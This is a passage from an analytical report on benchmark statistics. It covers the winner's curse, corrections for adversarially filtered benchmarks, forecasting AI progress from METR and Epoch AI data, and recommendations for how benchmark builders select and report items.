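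### Choosing the benchmark with the largest jump

A company that tests its new model on sixteen benchmarks may put the biggest improvement in the headline. Choosing the result this way can produce an ordinary winner's curse even if nobody filtered any of the benchmarks.

The standard remedy is shrinkage, which moves a noisy estimate towards the average of its group, and moves it further when the noise is larger. Efron and Morris (1975) give the formula in units where the noise is 1. In ordinary units it is

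corrected gain = M + (x − M) × T² ÷ (T² + S²)

x is the measured gain, M the average gain over all the benchmarks, T the standard deviation of the true gains (how widely they typically vary around M) and S the standard deviation of the noise. Suppose the headline gain is 20 points, the average gain is 8, the true gains have a spread of 6 and the noise is 4, which is about right for comparing two scores on 300 items. Then

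corrected gain = 8 + 12 × 36 ÷ 52 = 16.3

Nobody observes T directly, but measured gains vary because of both true differences and noise, so their variance is T² + S². If that variance is 52 and noise accounts for 16, T² is 36.

The size of the overstatement depends on how many benchmarks the company could choose from. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, derive the average overstatement for the best of K candidates. When the errors are independent, their formula reduces to

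overstatement = κ × S² ÷ √(T² + S²)

κ is the average value of the largest of K random draws from a standard bell curve, about 1.03 for four draws and 1.77 for sixteen. With the same spread and noise as before, the largest of four gains would be overstated by 2.3 points and the largest of sixteen by 3.9. The largest of sixteen would on average look like 20.8 points and really be 16.8, so a 20-point headline is roughly what this company should expect without doing anything remarkable.

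The shrinkage formula assumes that the true gains follow a bell curve. Bradley Efron's *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011) examines a way around this, which Herbert Robbins first reported in 1956:

corrected gain = x + S² × (slope of log g at x)

g is the density of the measured gains, meaning how common gains of each size are. Beyond the peak, larger gains become rarer, so the slope is negative and the correction lowers the estimate. In the example, if g is a bell curve with mean 8 and variance 52, the slope at 20 is −12 ÷ 52, or −0.23. Multiplying by 16 gives −3.7, and the corrected gain is again 16.3. The advantage is that g can have any shape, and statisticians can estimate it from the measured gains without knowing how the true ones are distributed.

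However, they need many measured gains to do so. The largest gain is at the edge of the data, where there are few others from which to estimate how fast g is falling. Forde and colleagues had this problem with the strongest genetic effects, and suggest at least 30 independent signals before relying on this method or on their bootstrap. A typical announcement reports fewer benchmarks than that, and several may test much the same thing. With so little data, the simpler formula is probably the better choice, although its answer depends on the assumed shape. Hayashi (2025) warns that the assumed distributions strongly affect the results in models of this kind.

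Economists have approached the problem with confidence intervals. Isaiah Andrews, Toru Kitagawa and Adam McCloskey, in *Inference on Winners* (2024), calculate which true values are compatible with the top option's result, given that it came first. This interval can be extremely wide when the leading options are nearly tied, so they also propose a hybrid version that limits its length. Berman, Zhang and Zhao, in *Valuing Winners* (2026), report that the hybrid is more stable than resampling methods, but that its intervals were wider than necessary in their simulations.

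Berman and colleagues studied experiments in which a company tests several options and adopts the one that performs best. They point out that the winner's estimated effect can differ both from its own true effect and from the largest true effect among the options. Suppose the benchmark with the largest measured gain shows 20 points, but its true gain is 16 and the true gain on another benchmark is 17. The estimate is 4 points above the chosen benchmark's true gain but only 3 above the largest true gain. The 4-point error is the one that matters to someone reading a reported gain on that benchmark.

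No correction did best in all the simulations. When the options were nearly equal, cross-fitting removed the bias best. This means picking the winner on one part of the data and measuring it on the rest, then swapping the parts and averaging the results. When one option was far ahead, leaving the estimate alone worked best, because that option would have won anyway. There was little bias to remove, and a correction mainly added noise. A company could do something similar to cross-fitting by choosing its headline benchmark using half of each benchmark's items and reporting the gain on the other half.

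None of these methods removes the effect of an adversarial filter. Shrinkage treats the error in a gain as noise that averages to zero, whereas the filter pushes every first gain upwards. If the running example's 42-point gain were one of the company's, the shrinkage formula would reduce it to 31.5 points, still far above the 7 points that reflect N's better performance on the pool. The average gain of 8 will also be too high if some of the other benchmarks are new and filtered. An evaluator should therefore correct each gain for its filter before shrinking the largest one.

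### Leaderboards and prompt searches

Several papers from 2026 correct AI scores for the winner's curse that arises from choosing among models or prompts, but they do not address filtered items.

*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) uses a bootstrap to correct the top score on a leaderboard, because the model in first place has often had some luck with the particular tasks in the test. For SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks and 173 entries, the method draws 268 tasks at random, allowing repeats, and ranks all the entries on them. It then subtracts the winner's score on all 500 tasks from its score on the draw. The average excess over 5,000 draws shows how much winning inflates a score. Because a smaller sample is noisier, the method multiplies this excess by √(268 ÷ 500), or 0.73, to get the correction for the full test.

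For SWE-bench Verified, the correction lowered the scores of the two tied leaders from 79.2% to 78.3%. That 0.9-point difference is larger than seven of the 13 increases in the record during 2025. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and the largest was for a set of only 50 tasks.

To check the method, Xu and colleagues repeatedly split each benchmark in half, picked the winner on one half and scored it on the other. The winner scored an average of 2.38 points lower on the second half, and the correction reduced this gap to 0.73. In a simulation with known true scores, the correction reduced the average error from 1.41 points to 0.21. But the typical error of a single score fell only from 1.97 points to 1.55, so the correction is much better at removing the average bias than at fixing any one score.

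In the running example, this bootstrap would leave the 42-point gain unchanged. F failed all 300 kept items in the filtering run, so it scores zero on every random draw from them. N ranks first in every draw, and its score averages 42%, the same as on the full set, so the correction is zero. Resampling the kept items can show how much the result depends on which of them were in the test, but it can't correct for the filter, which affected all of them.

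Splitting the items has the same limitation. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) considers developers who try many prompts on a benchmark and report the best score. Its procedure first fixes a shortlist of prompts and takes a separate set of items. It then splits these items many times, each time using one part to decide how much weight each prompt gets and the other to measure the result. In tests with eleven open models on MMLU-Pro, this sometimes changed the conclusion about whether a tuned prompt was better than the default. But in both parts of every split, the questions taken from the original MMLU had passed the same panel of eight models. Splitting therefore removes the advantage of having picked the best prompt, but not any handicap the filter imposes on those eight models.

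Hu and Tang's experiments are closer to item filtering because they measure the same system before and after a series of selections. Hu and Tang had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model proposed four new versions, and the best one replaced the current version if it scored higher on a small set of items. When the set had 16 items, the final scores on it were 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on unused items. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

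Most rewrites after the first made the model worse, but selection can make even those look like improvements. Suppose a rewrite lowers the model's true score by 5 points, and the noise in its measured effect is also 5 points. Hu and Tang calculate that if the loop accepts such a rewrite, the measured effect is on average 7.6 points too high, so a loss of 5 points looks like a gain of 2.6.

Hu and Tang corrected for this by scoring both the first and the last instruction on 64 items that had played no part in the selection. This removed the bias on average, though individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. For a filtered benchmark, rerunning F and N on the kept items only partly protects against this bias. To match Hu and Tang's check, an evaluator would need items chosen without using F.

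### Corrections that don't work

One possible correction is to give some of the kept items more weight, so that together they represent the original pool. Pollsters do this when too few young people answer a survey, and the general method is called inverse probability weighting. If an item had a one-in-four chance of staying in the benchmark, it counts four times, representing itself and three similar items that the filter removed.

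Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) explain in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* that this works only if the original selection was partly random and the probabilities are known. An item that F always solves has no chance of being kept, so no kept item can represent it. Items that F almost always solves pose nearly the same problem. With the Beta distribution from the running example, F has a success rate above 99% on about 310 of the 1,000 items, and the filter keeps an average of 0.5 of these. More often than not, nearly a third of the pool would have no representative at all. When one of these items did survive, it would need a weight of more than 100, and how N scores would depend mostly on whether N happened to solve it.

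An evaluator might instead fit a statistical model that estimates a difficulty for each item and an ability for each AI model. These estimates will be misleading if they use F's answers from the filtering run. F failed every kept item on that run, so the fitted model will place all of them beyond F's ability, although F would solve 28% on another try. N will then appear to have an ability that F completely lacks. Fitting the model to half of the kept items and checking it on the other half won't reveal the error, because F's score is zero on both halves. Leaving out the filtering run and using fresh answers from F and several outside models solves this problem.

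A score on the filtered benchmark doesn't show how model N would do on the discarded items. Bastani and colleagues warn about filling in results that nobody observed. They simulated a program that assigns refugees to cities, in which no way of assigning them could beat chance. A common method predicts how each refugee would do in the cities they were not sent to, then uses the predictions to evaluate a new assignment. This method produced estimated employment gains of around 60%. They show that such errors can persist even when the predictions are accurate on the existing data and the evaluation uses a separate sample.

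In the running example, an evaluator who has only the kept items might reason that the discarded ones were easier and predict that N would solve all 700. N would then score 82.6% on the pool and its gain would be 12.6 points, the upper limit. The true gain is only 5 points because N fails 76 of the discarded items, which the evaluator can discover only by running N on some of them.

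## How should forecasters use scores from filtered benchmarks?

Forecasters who extrapolate from a low launch score on a filtered benchmark underestimate the next model's score. When that model comes out, readers see the jump in scores and overestimate how much progress it represents.

Both mistakes appear in the running example, where the filter model F scores 70% on the pool and 0% on the kept items. A forecaster who knows that each new model gains about five points on tests like the pool might add five to zero and predict 5% for N. Someone who also knows that the filter magnifies gains would divide five by 0.3 and predict 17%. N actually scores 42%, so its developer can announce a 42-point gain even though N is only five points better than F on the pool. People who then expect another 42-point gain will predict 84% for the next model, but it scores 49%.

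### Making a forecast

Forecasters should first find out which models were used to filter the benchmark and by what rule. This is usually in the paper that introduces the benchmark. They should exclude scores from the filtering run when charting progress. Testing a filter model again gives a better estimate of its ability, but the estimate is still too low because the filter also selected questions that the model consistently gets wrong.

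Outside models give the best starting point, and they don't have to be new. A forecaster can run two or three older ones on launch day and extend the curve from there. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, note that benchmark scores generally follow an S-shaped curve over time. Converting scores to log-odds makes such a curve roughly straight:

log-odds = ln(score ÷ (1 − score))

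In log-odds, a rise from 2% to 4% is 0.7 and a rise from 10% to 20% is 0.8, but a rise from 10% to 12% is only 0.2. The table shows the method applied to the running example, with φ set to 0.5 throughout. The forecasts extend a straight line through the log-odds scores of the two older outside models.

| Outside model | Score on the pool | Score on the kept items | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older, weaker than F | 65% | 29% | |
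| Older, as strong as F | 70% | 35% | |
| N | 75% | 42% | 42% |
| Next model | 80% | 49% | 49% |
| The one after | 85% | 58% | 57% |
| The one after that | 90% | 67% | 64% |

Real scores will be messier than this. Log-odds are also risky to use with an uncorrected launch score, because small differences near zero become large on that scale. If F scored 1% on a rerun and N scored 42%, the same method would predict 98% for the next model.

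With only one outside score, a forecaster can use pool scores to predict the next model's score on the kept items. N scored 75% on the pool and 42% on the kept items, and F scored 70% on the pool. Putting these scores into the formula for an outside model gives a φ of 0.5. If the forecaster expects the next model to score 80% on the pool, based on the trend on unfiltered tests, the formula gives a predicted score of 49% on the kept items. Forecasters usually have to estimate the pool scores from a similar unfiltered test, and an error of two points in the next model's pool score changes the prediction by about three points.

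Before any outside model has a score, φ has to come from other benchmarks. Chen's averages of 0.38 to 0.53 would give predictions between 48% and 57%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found a much higher average correlation between models, about 0.73, which would lower the prediction to 35%. Their tasks take people from one second to 30 hours, so many are easy or hard for almost every model. They also ran each model about eight times per task, which removes much of the luck. A forecaster should take φ from single runs on a benchmark with a range of difficulty similar to that of the filtered one.

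Flawed items lower the forecast further. If 9% of the kept items are impossible to get right, as in the earlier example with a 70% filter model, a forecast of 49% becomes 45%.

The last step is to compare the forecast, and later the result, with measures that weren't built by selecting items that models failed. If the filtered score jumps while scores on similar unfiltered tests barely change, the filter is a likely explanation, but so is training aimed at the benchmark.

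### Forecasting Humanity's Last Exam

Models scored low on Humanity's Last Exam at launch, but Phan and colleagues, who built the benchmark, thought it "plausible" that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025, because other benchmarks had recently gone from near-zero to near-perfect scores in a short time. This was slightly too optimistic, at least for models without tools. The highest score as of 12 February 2026 was 48.4%, and by April Claude Mythos Preview had reached 56.8%.

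The table shows how well the forecasting method would have predicted, in August 2025, the best score without tools in April 2026. GPT-5 had just scored 25.3%. The forecasts start from three models' scores from early 2025 and extend the pace of improvement over the seven months up to August for another eight months.

| Starting model | Its score | Forecast from points | Forecast from log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
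| o1 (filter model) | 8.0% | 45% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (outside model) | 8.5% | 45% | 60% |
| o3-mini (outside model) | 13.4% | 39% | 45% |

Replacing o1 with DeepSeek-R1, an outside model of about the same strength, changes the forecast by two points at most. Switching from points to log-odds raises the forecast by 6 to 17 points. Using o3-mini instead of DeepSeek-R1 as the outside model lowers the log-odds forecast by 15 points, so the choice of outside model matters far more here than removing the filter's effect.

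Errors in the answer key also affect the forecast. If a quarter of the questions are impossible to get right as marked, the forecaster can divide each score by 0.75, extend the line in log-odds and multiply the result by 0.75. The forecast from DeepSeek-R1 then falls from 60% to 53%. The actual score, 56.8%, lies between the two forecasts, but one outcome can't show which adjustment was right.

### Why were so many forecasts too low?

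*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI researchers also underestimated it, but by less. Many of the forecasts come from LEAP, a forecasting panel that Todd joined in August 2025.

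| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
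| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a mathematics problem as hard as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of a 2024 survey of AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd forecast higher scores on the two benchmarks than most people did. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, models had already reached 40% by the end of 2025, eight points above Todd's forecast for the end of 2026.

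FrontierMath may not be a filtered benchmark. If its builders did reject problems that models could solve, the filter models would date from 2024 or very early 2025. By August 2025 forecasters could already see the scores of newer models, so most of the filter's distortion would have been over by then. Even if filtering accounted for the full 35 points from the running example, which is far more than the filter on Humanity's Last Exam could explain, 27 points of the 62-point miss would remain unexplained. A strict filter also tends to increase the share of flawed problems, and a score of 94% suggests that FrontierMath has few of them.

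The other misses are even harder to attribute to filtering. A company's revenue, the share of work that people do with AI, and the date of a mathematical proof don't depend on selecting questions that a model failed. Forecasters underestimated progress on these measures too, so they must have been wrong about something more general.

Todd gives two reasons for the early forecasts. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster pace would last, so Todd often predicted something halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who makes that mistake will misread any low score, whether a filter lowered it or the questions are hard. A filtered launch score adds to the error, but judging by this record, the filter probably explains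 little of how Todd's forecasts turned out.

Some forecasts of AI progress were too high. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded AI 2027, a detailed scenario of very fast AI progress that they helped write. They found that quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, and raised that estimate to roughly 75% after more data came in. People who know the benchmarks well can therefore still expect too much progress.

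### METR's time horizon

Measures built without a model filter also show fast progress, so filtering doesn't account for the overall trend. The best-known of these comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

Kwa and colleagues at METR argue that benchmarks often bias the comparison between models and people by selecting tasks that current models do poorly on relative to people. They name HellaSwag and Humanity's Last Exam as examples. The same selection also inflates later gains in model scores.

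They measure difficulty by human time instead. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in the time that skilled people take, that the model completes half the time. The original set had 170 tasks. In one of the shortest, the model picks out the shell script from four file names, which takes a person about three seconds. In an eight-hour task, it speeds up a program that tests trading strategies. METR recorded more than 800 attempts by people, a total of 2,529 hours of work, then ran the models on the same tasks and fitted a curve for each:

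chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is 50%.

METR's task set includes tasks easy enough for models from 2019, and METR doesn't rate a task's difficulty by whether models fail it. If METR had removed every task that one model solved, an equally strong outside model would look much worse. With a φ of 0.5, it would complete only a quarter of the remaining tasks at the length where it normally completes half.

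GPT-2, released in 2019, had a time horizon of two seconds, while o3 reached 110 minutes in 2025. Over that period, the horizon doubled about every 207 days, or 3.4-fold growth per year. Using only models from 2024, Kwa and colleagues got a doubling time of 143 days, or nearly sixfold growth per year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), a November 2026 update, reported that progress on skills relevant to AI research was still rapid.

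The update also adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Choosing new tasks because current models fail them would create a filter effect, but choosing them for their length doesn't.

The time horizon has other biases, most obviously from the human completion times it relies on. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that METR had only about three successful attempts per task, recruited people mainly through its staff's professional network and paid them by the hour, so slow workers earned more, although there were bonuses for speed. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's own engineers to fix problems in METR's code. If people who know the work are that much faster, a model with a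 five-hour horizon may be doing work that takes an expert an hour or less.

If every human time were too long by the same factor, every horizon would be too long by that factor and the doubling time wouldn't change. Witkin replies that the errors probably differ by task length. Specialists might save much more time on long tasks than on short ones, in which case the true doubling time is longer. Witkin also notes that about a third of the tasks in METR's main source have public solutions, which models may have seen in training.

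ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested the first objection by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were much less certain. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and an error as large as the typical difference between people could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, the long tasks would look too short and progress would be faster than METR reports, which is the opposite of what Witkin expects.

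A tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans also doesn't always add the same difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks to convert human time into difficulty for AI, and found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. A model whose time horizon rose from 2 to 30 minutes would show a large jump for little progress, much as models do on filtered benchmarks. Leading models had passed this range by the time o3's time horizon reached 110 minutes, so this effect can't explain growth since then.

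Very long horizons are hard to measure. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. Only weeks later, after METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra called this prediction much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). But the 95% confidence interval for METR's estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model had solved nearly all the tasks in the set. In November, Kinniment and colleagues wrote that capabilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

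The most important limit is that METR's original tasks all have answers a program can score. Newsroom America reports that, on tasks that call for judgement, METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from benchmarks with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own work. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the METR trend would predict. So the fast doubling of time horizons is good evidence of progress on well-defined software tasks, but much weaker evidence about the rest of a researcher's job.

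### Epoch AI's index

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. No benchmark covers the whole range from early models to current ones, because old tests become too easy and new ones are too hard for old models. But many models have scores on several tests, and these overlaps make it possible to link them. Ho and colleagues describe the method, which assumes that

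score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope, which is steeper when the benchmark's items are similar in difficulty. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Fitting estimates all the values together to bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. The 2025 version used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

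The units are arbitrary, so the scale has to be fixed by choice. Ho and colleagues set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. The published index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026). A different choice would shift or stretch every model's value in the same way, so it doesn't matter that WinoGrande is a filtered benchmark.

Filtering could also affect the index by making progress look too fast. If a filter model scores too low on a benchmark, the calculation will underestimate that model's capability and overestimate the benchmark's difficulty. Later models that do well on the benchmark will then look too capable.

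At least five of the 38 benchmarks were filtered in some way: ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag, WinoGrande, Adversarial NLI and BIG-Bench Hard. The first four used filter models from 2019 or earlier, and BIG-Bench Hard selected tasks using results from 2022 or earlier. Recent models weren't used in any of these filters, so the filters should hardly affect comparisons between them. Humanity's Last Exam wasn't among the 38. Each model also has about seven scores on average, which limits how much one distorted score can change its estimated capability.

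A similar bias can arise without any filter. Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet. When nearly all scores are close to zero, they can't be used to estimate how much better a model would have to be to reach 50%. Forecasters who rely on a new benchmark's launch scores have the same problem.

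On this scale, the best models improved by 0.55 units a year, about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Progress sped up around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. Ho and colleagues warn that their method for detecting such changes gives many false alarms, averaging 38% in simulations where nothing had changed. But Kwa and colleagues also saw signs of faster growth in 2024 on tasks that weren't chosen because models failed them, which makes a real change more likely.

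Epoch AI later found an acceleration on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train models on the results. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test in which models can't use external tools, but it might have missed one because it had only about a year of earlier data.

Forecasters can check whether filtering contributes to the index's trend, because Epoch AI has published the code. They could leave out the five filtered benchmarks, and any newer ones whose builders screened questions against models, then recalculate the yearly gain. If the gain stayed close to 0.55 units after adjusting for the change of scale, filtering would have made little difference to the trend.

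## Should benchmark builders stop filtering, and what should they report?

A forecaster who wants to correct a gain on a filtered benchmark usually has to take φ from another test, because the builder discarded the items that the filter model solved. Builders could prevent this and still make hard benchmarks, mainly by keeping some of the solved items and publishing each model's result on each item.

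### The case for low launch scores

Ofir Press, a co-creator of the programming benchmark SWE-bench, advises builders to aim for tests on which models would score "-200% at launch", according to Chen's *State of Benchmarks*. Press uses this impossible score to describe questions so hard that models could improve threefold and still get zero.

Easy tests stop being useful very quickly. Wei, in *Successful language model evals*, recalls that people stopped using GLUE and SuperGLUE because it became hard to show big gains on them. Replacing a benchmark is also expensive. A speaker in Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* estimates that tests like FrontierMath cost millions of dollars to build and are useful for one or two years.

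Li, Kaiyom and colleagues (2025), in *AutoBencher*, turn these aims into quantities that a program can maximise when it searches for test topics:

difficulty = 1 − the best existing model's score

separability = the average distance of the models' scores from their mean

Difficulty and separability can conflict. If every model scores zero, difficulty is at its maximum but separability is zero, so the test can't distinguish a good model from a bad one. When ProgramBench, a test of writing whole programs, launched in 2026, every leading model scored 0%, though a GPT model scored above zero about a week later, according to an interview published by Snorkel AI.

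Filtering is an easy way to lower scores, and its defenders argue that it loses little useful information. Gupta and colleagues point out that an item every model solves can't help rank them and only adds to the cost of running the test. Their filter removed 69% of the ARC science questions. The top score fell from 93.9% to 83.0%, and only the bottom two of the eleven ranked models changed places.

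This argument is right about items that every model solves, but filtering with one model removes many other items too. In the running example, the newer model N fails 76 of the 700 items that the filter model F solved, so those items contain information about N.

The kept items are still more informative than average. Two outside models that score 75% and 80% on the pool are 7.5 points apart on the 300 kept items, instead of 5. If φ between the two models is 0.5 on both sets, those 300 items separate them about as reliably as 480 items drawn at random from the pool. All 1,000 items would separate them even more reliably, and the builder has already paid people to write them. So filtering wastes some of the money spent on writing items but saves money on running and reviewing them. The savings can be large when each task takes an AI agent hours or each question needs an expert reviewer.

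### What the critics object to

Bowman and Dahl say that items current models fail are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. Their main concern is validity, meaning that a model with a clearly higher score should be better at the task. A filter can remove nearly every item that tests a skill the filter model already has. For example, if the filter model handles negation well, few questions about negation will remain in a reading test, and a later model that is bad at negation will lose almost no points.

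They also worry that developers might deliberately avoid the data used to train the filter model, since a model can do well on a filtered test merely by making different mistakes from the filter model. They propose instead testing models often on an ordinary benchmark and holding occasional contests that measure how hard it is for people to write items that each system gets wrong. Because people target each system separately in these contests, no model is at a special disadvantage.

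Goel raises a different objection, that a low score at launch does little to predict what will happen once developers start training for the test. Goel suggests imagining a model trained on enough similar items to score 90%, then asking what that model still couldn't do. For example, at least half of the questions in MMMU-Pro, a test of image understanding, can be answered without seeing the images.

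PostTrainBench, a newer case, gives an AI agent ten hours and one graphics processor to improve a small model. People read it as a measure of progress towards AI that improves itself. The two best agents mostly trained the small model on reasoning written by a stronger one, but a company that already has the strongest model has no stronger one to train it on.

Goel wants builders to look for such shortcuts before release, by tuning prompts, training small models on the data or asking a coding agent to find exploits. The aim is to minimise the score that a determined developer could get a model to reach without the intended skill. Filtering with a current model doesn't achieve this, because the model will fail items whose shortcuts it hasn't yet found, and those items will stay in the benchmark.

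### Where they disagree

None of them objects to hard tests. Bowman and Dahl say benchmarks need to be much harder, much larger or both. Goel says benchmark builders can fix shortcuts and still have hard benchmarks, and that fixing them makes the benchmarks last longer. Goel also credits Press with making the point about shortcuts earlier, though in a section of extra guidelines that people overlook.

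Press and Bercovich disagree about what a model's failure proves. Press's standard is much stricter than an ordinary filter, because if a far better model would still fail a question, today's model did not miss it through bad luck. An ordinary filter can include such misses, since F solves 28% of its own failures on a second try. A failure may also mean that the task is faulty. Bercovich, in *What Makes a Good Terminal Bench Task*, says that a failure should teach us something about the model, and recommends reading failed runs to check whether the instructions or tests need fixing.

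Goel's approach may also involve deleting items because of what a model did, which looks like filtering, but the reason for deleting them is different. An item is a bad test of the skill if a model picks the right answer without seeing the question, but there may be nothing wrong with an item that a model answers correctly after reading the question. AFLite, the algorithm behind WinoGrande, attempted to delete the first kind of item, which seems much easier to defend than dropping every item a model solves.

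The remaining disagreement is about what the score is for. Choosing between the two best models requires items that separate them, while measuring how much AI has improved at programming requires the easier items as well. A builder can serve both purposes by releasing the whole pool and marking the hard part, as SWE-Bench Pro V2 does with its "Hard" split. This is the simplest solution wherever running the full set is affordable.

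### Letting people set the difficulty

A builder can also choose hard items without consulting any model. METR does this by judging difficulty by how long tasks take people. At least two people had solved every task in ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles, in under two attempts, according to Greg Kamradt's announcement (quoted in Willison, 2025). Reasoning models scored in single digits at launch. GPT-5.2-Pro reached 54% within the year (*State of Benchmarks*).

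Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* describes a set of open mathematics problems that people have tried and failed to solve, but where a program can check a proposed solution. The set is fair for comparing AI models with each other, because no problem was chosen because a model failed it, but it would be unfair for comparing AI with people, who score zero by construction.

The main requirement is human time, about 15 hours per task for METR's original set. The choice of people matters too. *Nobody is Doing AI Benchmarking Right* complains that builders can make a test look harder to beat by using above-average people as the human baseline. That distorts the comparison between people and AI, but it doesn't change the gap between two models if the items stay the same.

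A test that is hard for people may also be easy for AI, so builders are tempted to check it on current models. Kamradt describes ARC-AGI's aim as tasks that are easy for people and hard or impossible for AI. Anyone who pursues that aim by trying out puzzles on current models is filtering again, even if people can solve every puzzle that remains. ARC-AGI-3, the next version, kept this contrast. AI Engineer (2026) reports that people could solve every task to some degree, while leading models scored below 1% at launch on a scale that compares their efficiency with people's.

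### Larger panels and split panels

A builder who does filter can reduce the handicap on each filter model by using more filter models. But the extra penalty for having models from the same family on the panel doesn't shrink in the same way. On MMLU, it stayed between 0.25 and 1.26 points at every panel size Li tried. Choosing filter models from different families helps with this, and Gupta and colleagues took their seven from seven organisations. Li didn't test whether a more varied panel produces a better ranking.

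Benchmark builders can also avoid scoring any model on items selected using its own results. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, did this with stored results from five benchmarks. They divided the models' owners, meaning whoever had released each model, into two halves. Using the models from one half, they kept the 50% of items on which families such as Llama and Qwen differed least after adjusting for ability. They scored the other owners' models on these items, then repeated the process with the two halves swapped.

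The overall order hardly changed, and only 2.5% to 4.2% of all comparisons between models from different families reversed. The table shows the pairs that had been within one point of each other. For comparison, it also includes random sets of the same length with a similar mix of items.

| Benchmark | Close pairs reversed on the selected items | Close pairs reversed on random items |
|---|---|---|
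| MMLU-Pro | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 33.8% | 34.7% |

These figures show that a lead of under one point often depends on which items are in the test. They don't measure the effect of an adversarial filter, because Zheng and Yang selected for balance between families, not for difficulty. The effect is nearly as large on MMLU, which had no such filter, as on MMLU-Pro.

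The same split would work for an adversarial filter. Each half of the developers' models would choose the items for scoring the other half, so no model would help choose the items it is scored on. However, different developers release models built on the same base, so a Llama descendant in one half can still choose items that expose the weaknesses of a Llama descendant in the other. Li notes that nobody has measured how much of the handicap remains as a result. The two halves also get different items, so a builder can't directly compare a model in one half with a model in the other. Later models avoid this second problem because they can take both sets.

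### Keeping a share of the solved items

Gupta and colleagues tagged the easy items they put back into their benchmark so that people would notice if future models could no longer solve them. Tagging easy items this way also lets an evaluator estimate scores on the whole pool.

In the running example, the builder would keep all 300 items that F failed and a random 70 of the 700 that it solved. Each item then gets a weight:

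weight = items in its group ÷ items kept from its group

Zheng and Yang use this formula to preserve the mix of subjects and difficulty levels in their selected sets. Here it weights the items F failed by 1 and the items F solved by 10. Suppose N solves 126 of the items F failed, as before, and 62 of the 70 items F solved.

| F's result | Items in the pool | Items kept | Weight | Solved by N | Weighted total |
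|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 300 | 300 | 1 | 126 | 126 |
| Solved | 700 | 70 | 10 | 62 | 620 |
| All | 1,000 | 370 | | 188 | 746 |

N's estimated score on the pool is 746 ÷ 1,000, or 74.6%, close to the true 75%. F scores exactly 70% on the filtering run, because its successes now count as well as its failures. The estimated gain is 4.6 points instead of 42. The same counts give an estimate of 0.49 for φ, whose true value is 0.5, so there is no need to use a value from another benchmark.

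Weighting works here, unlike on an ordinary filtered benchmark, because each item F solved had a known chance of staying.

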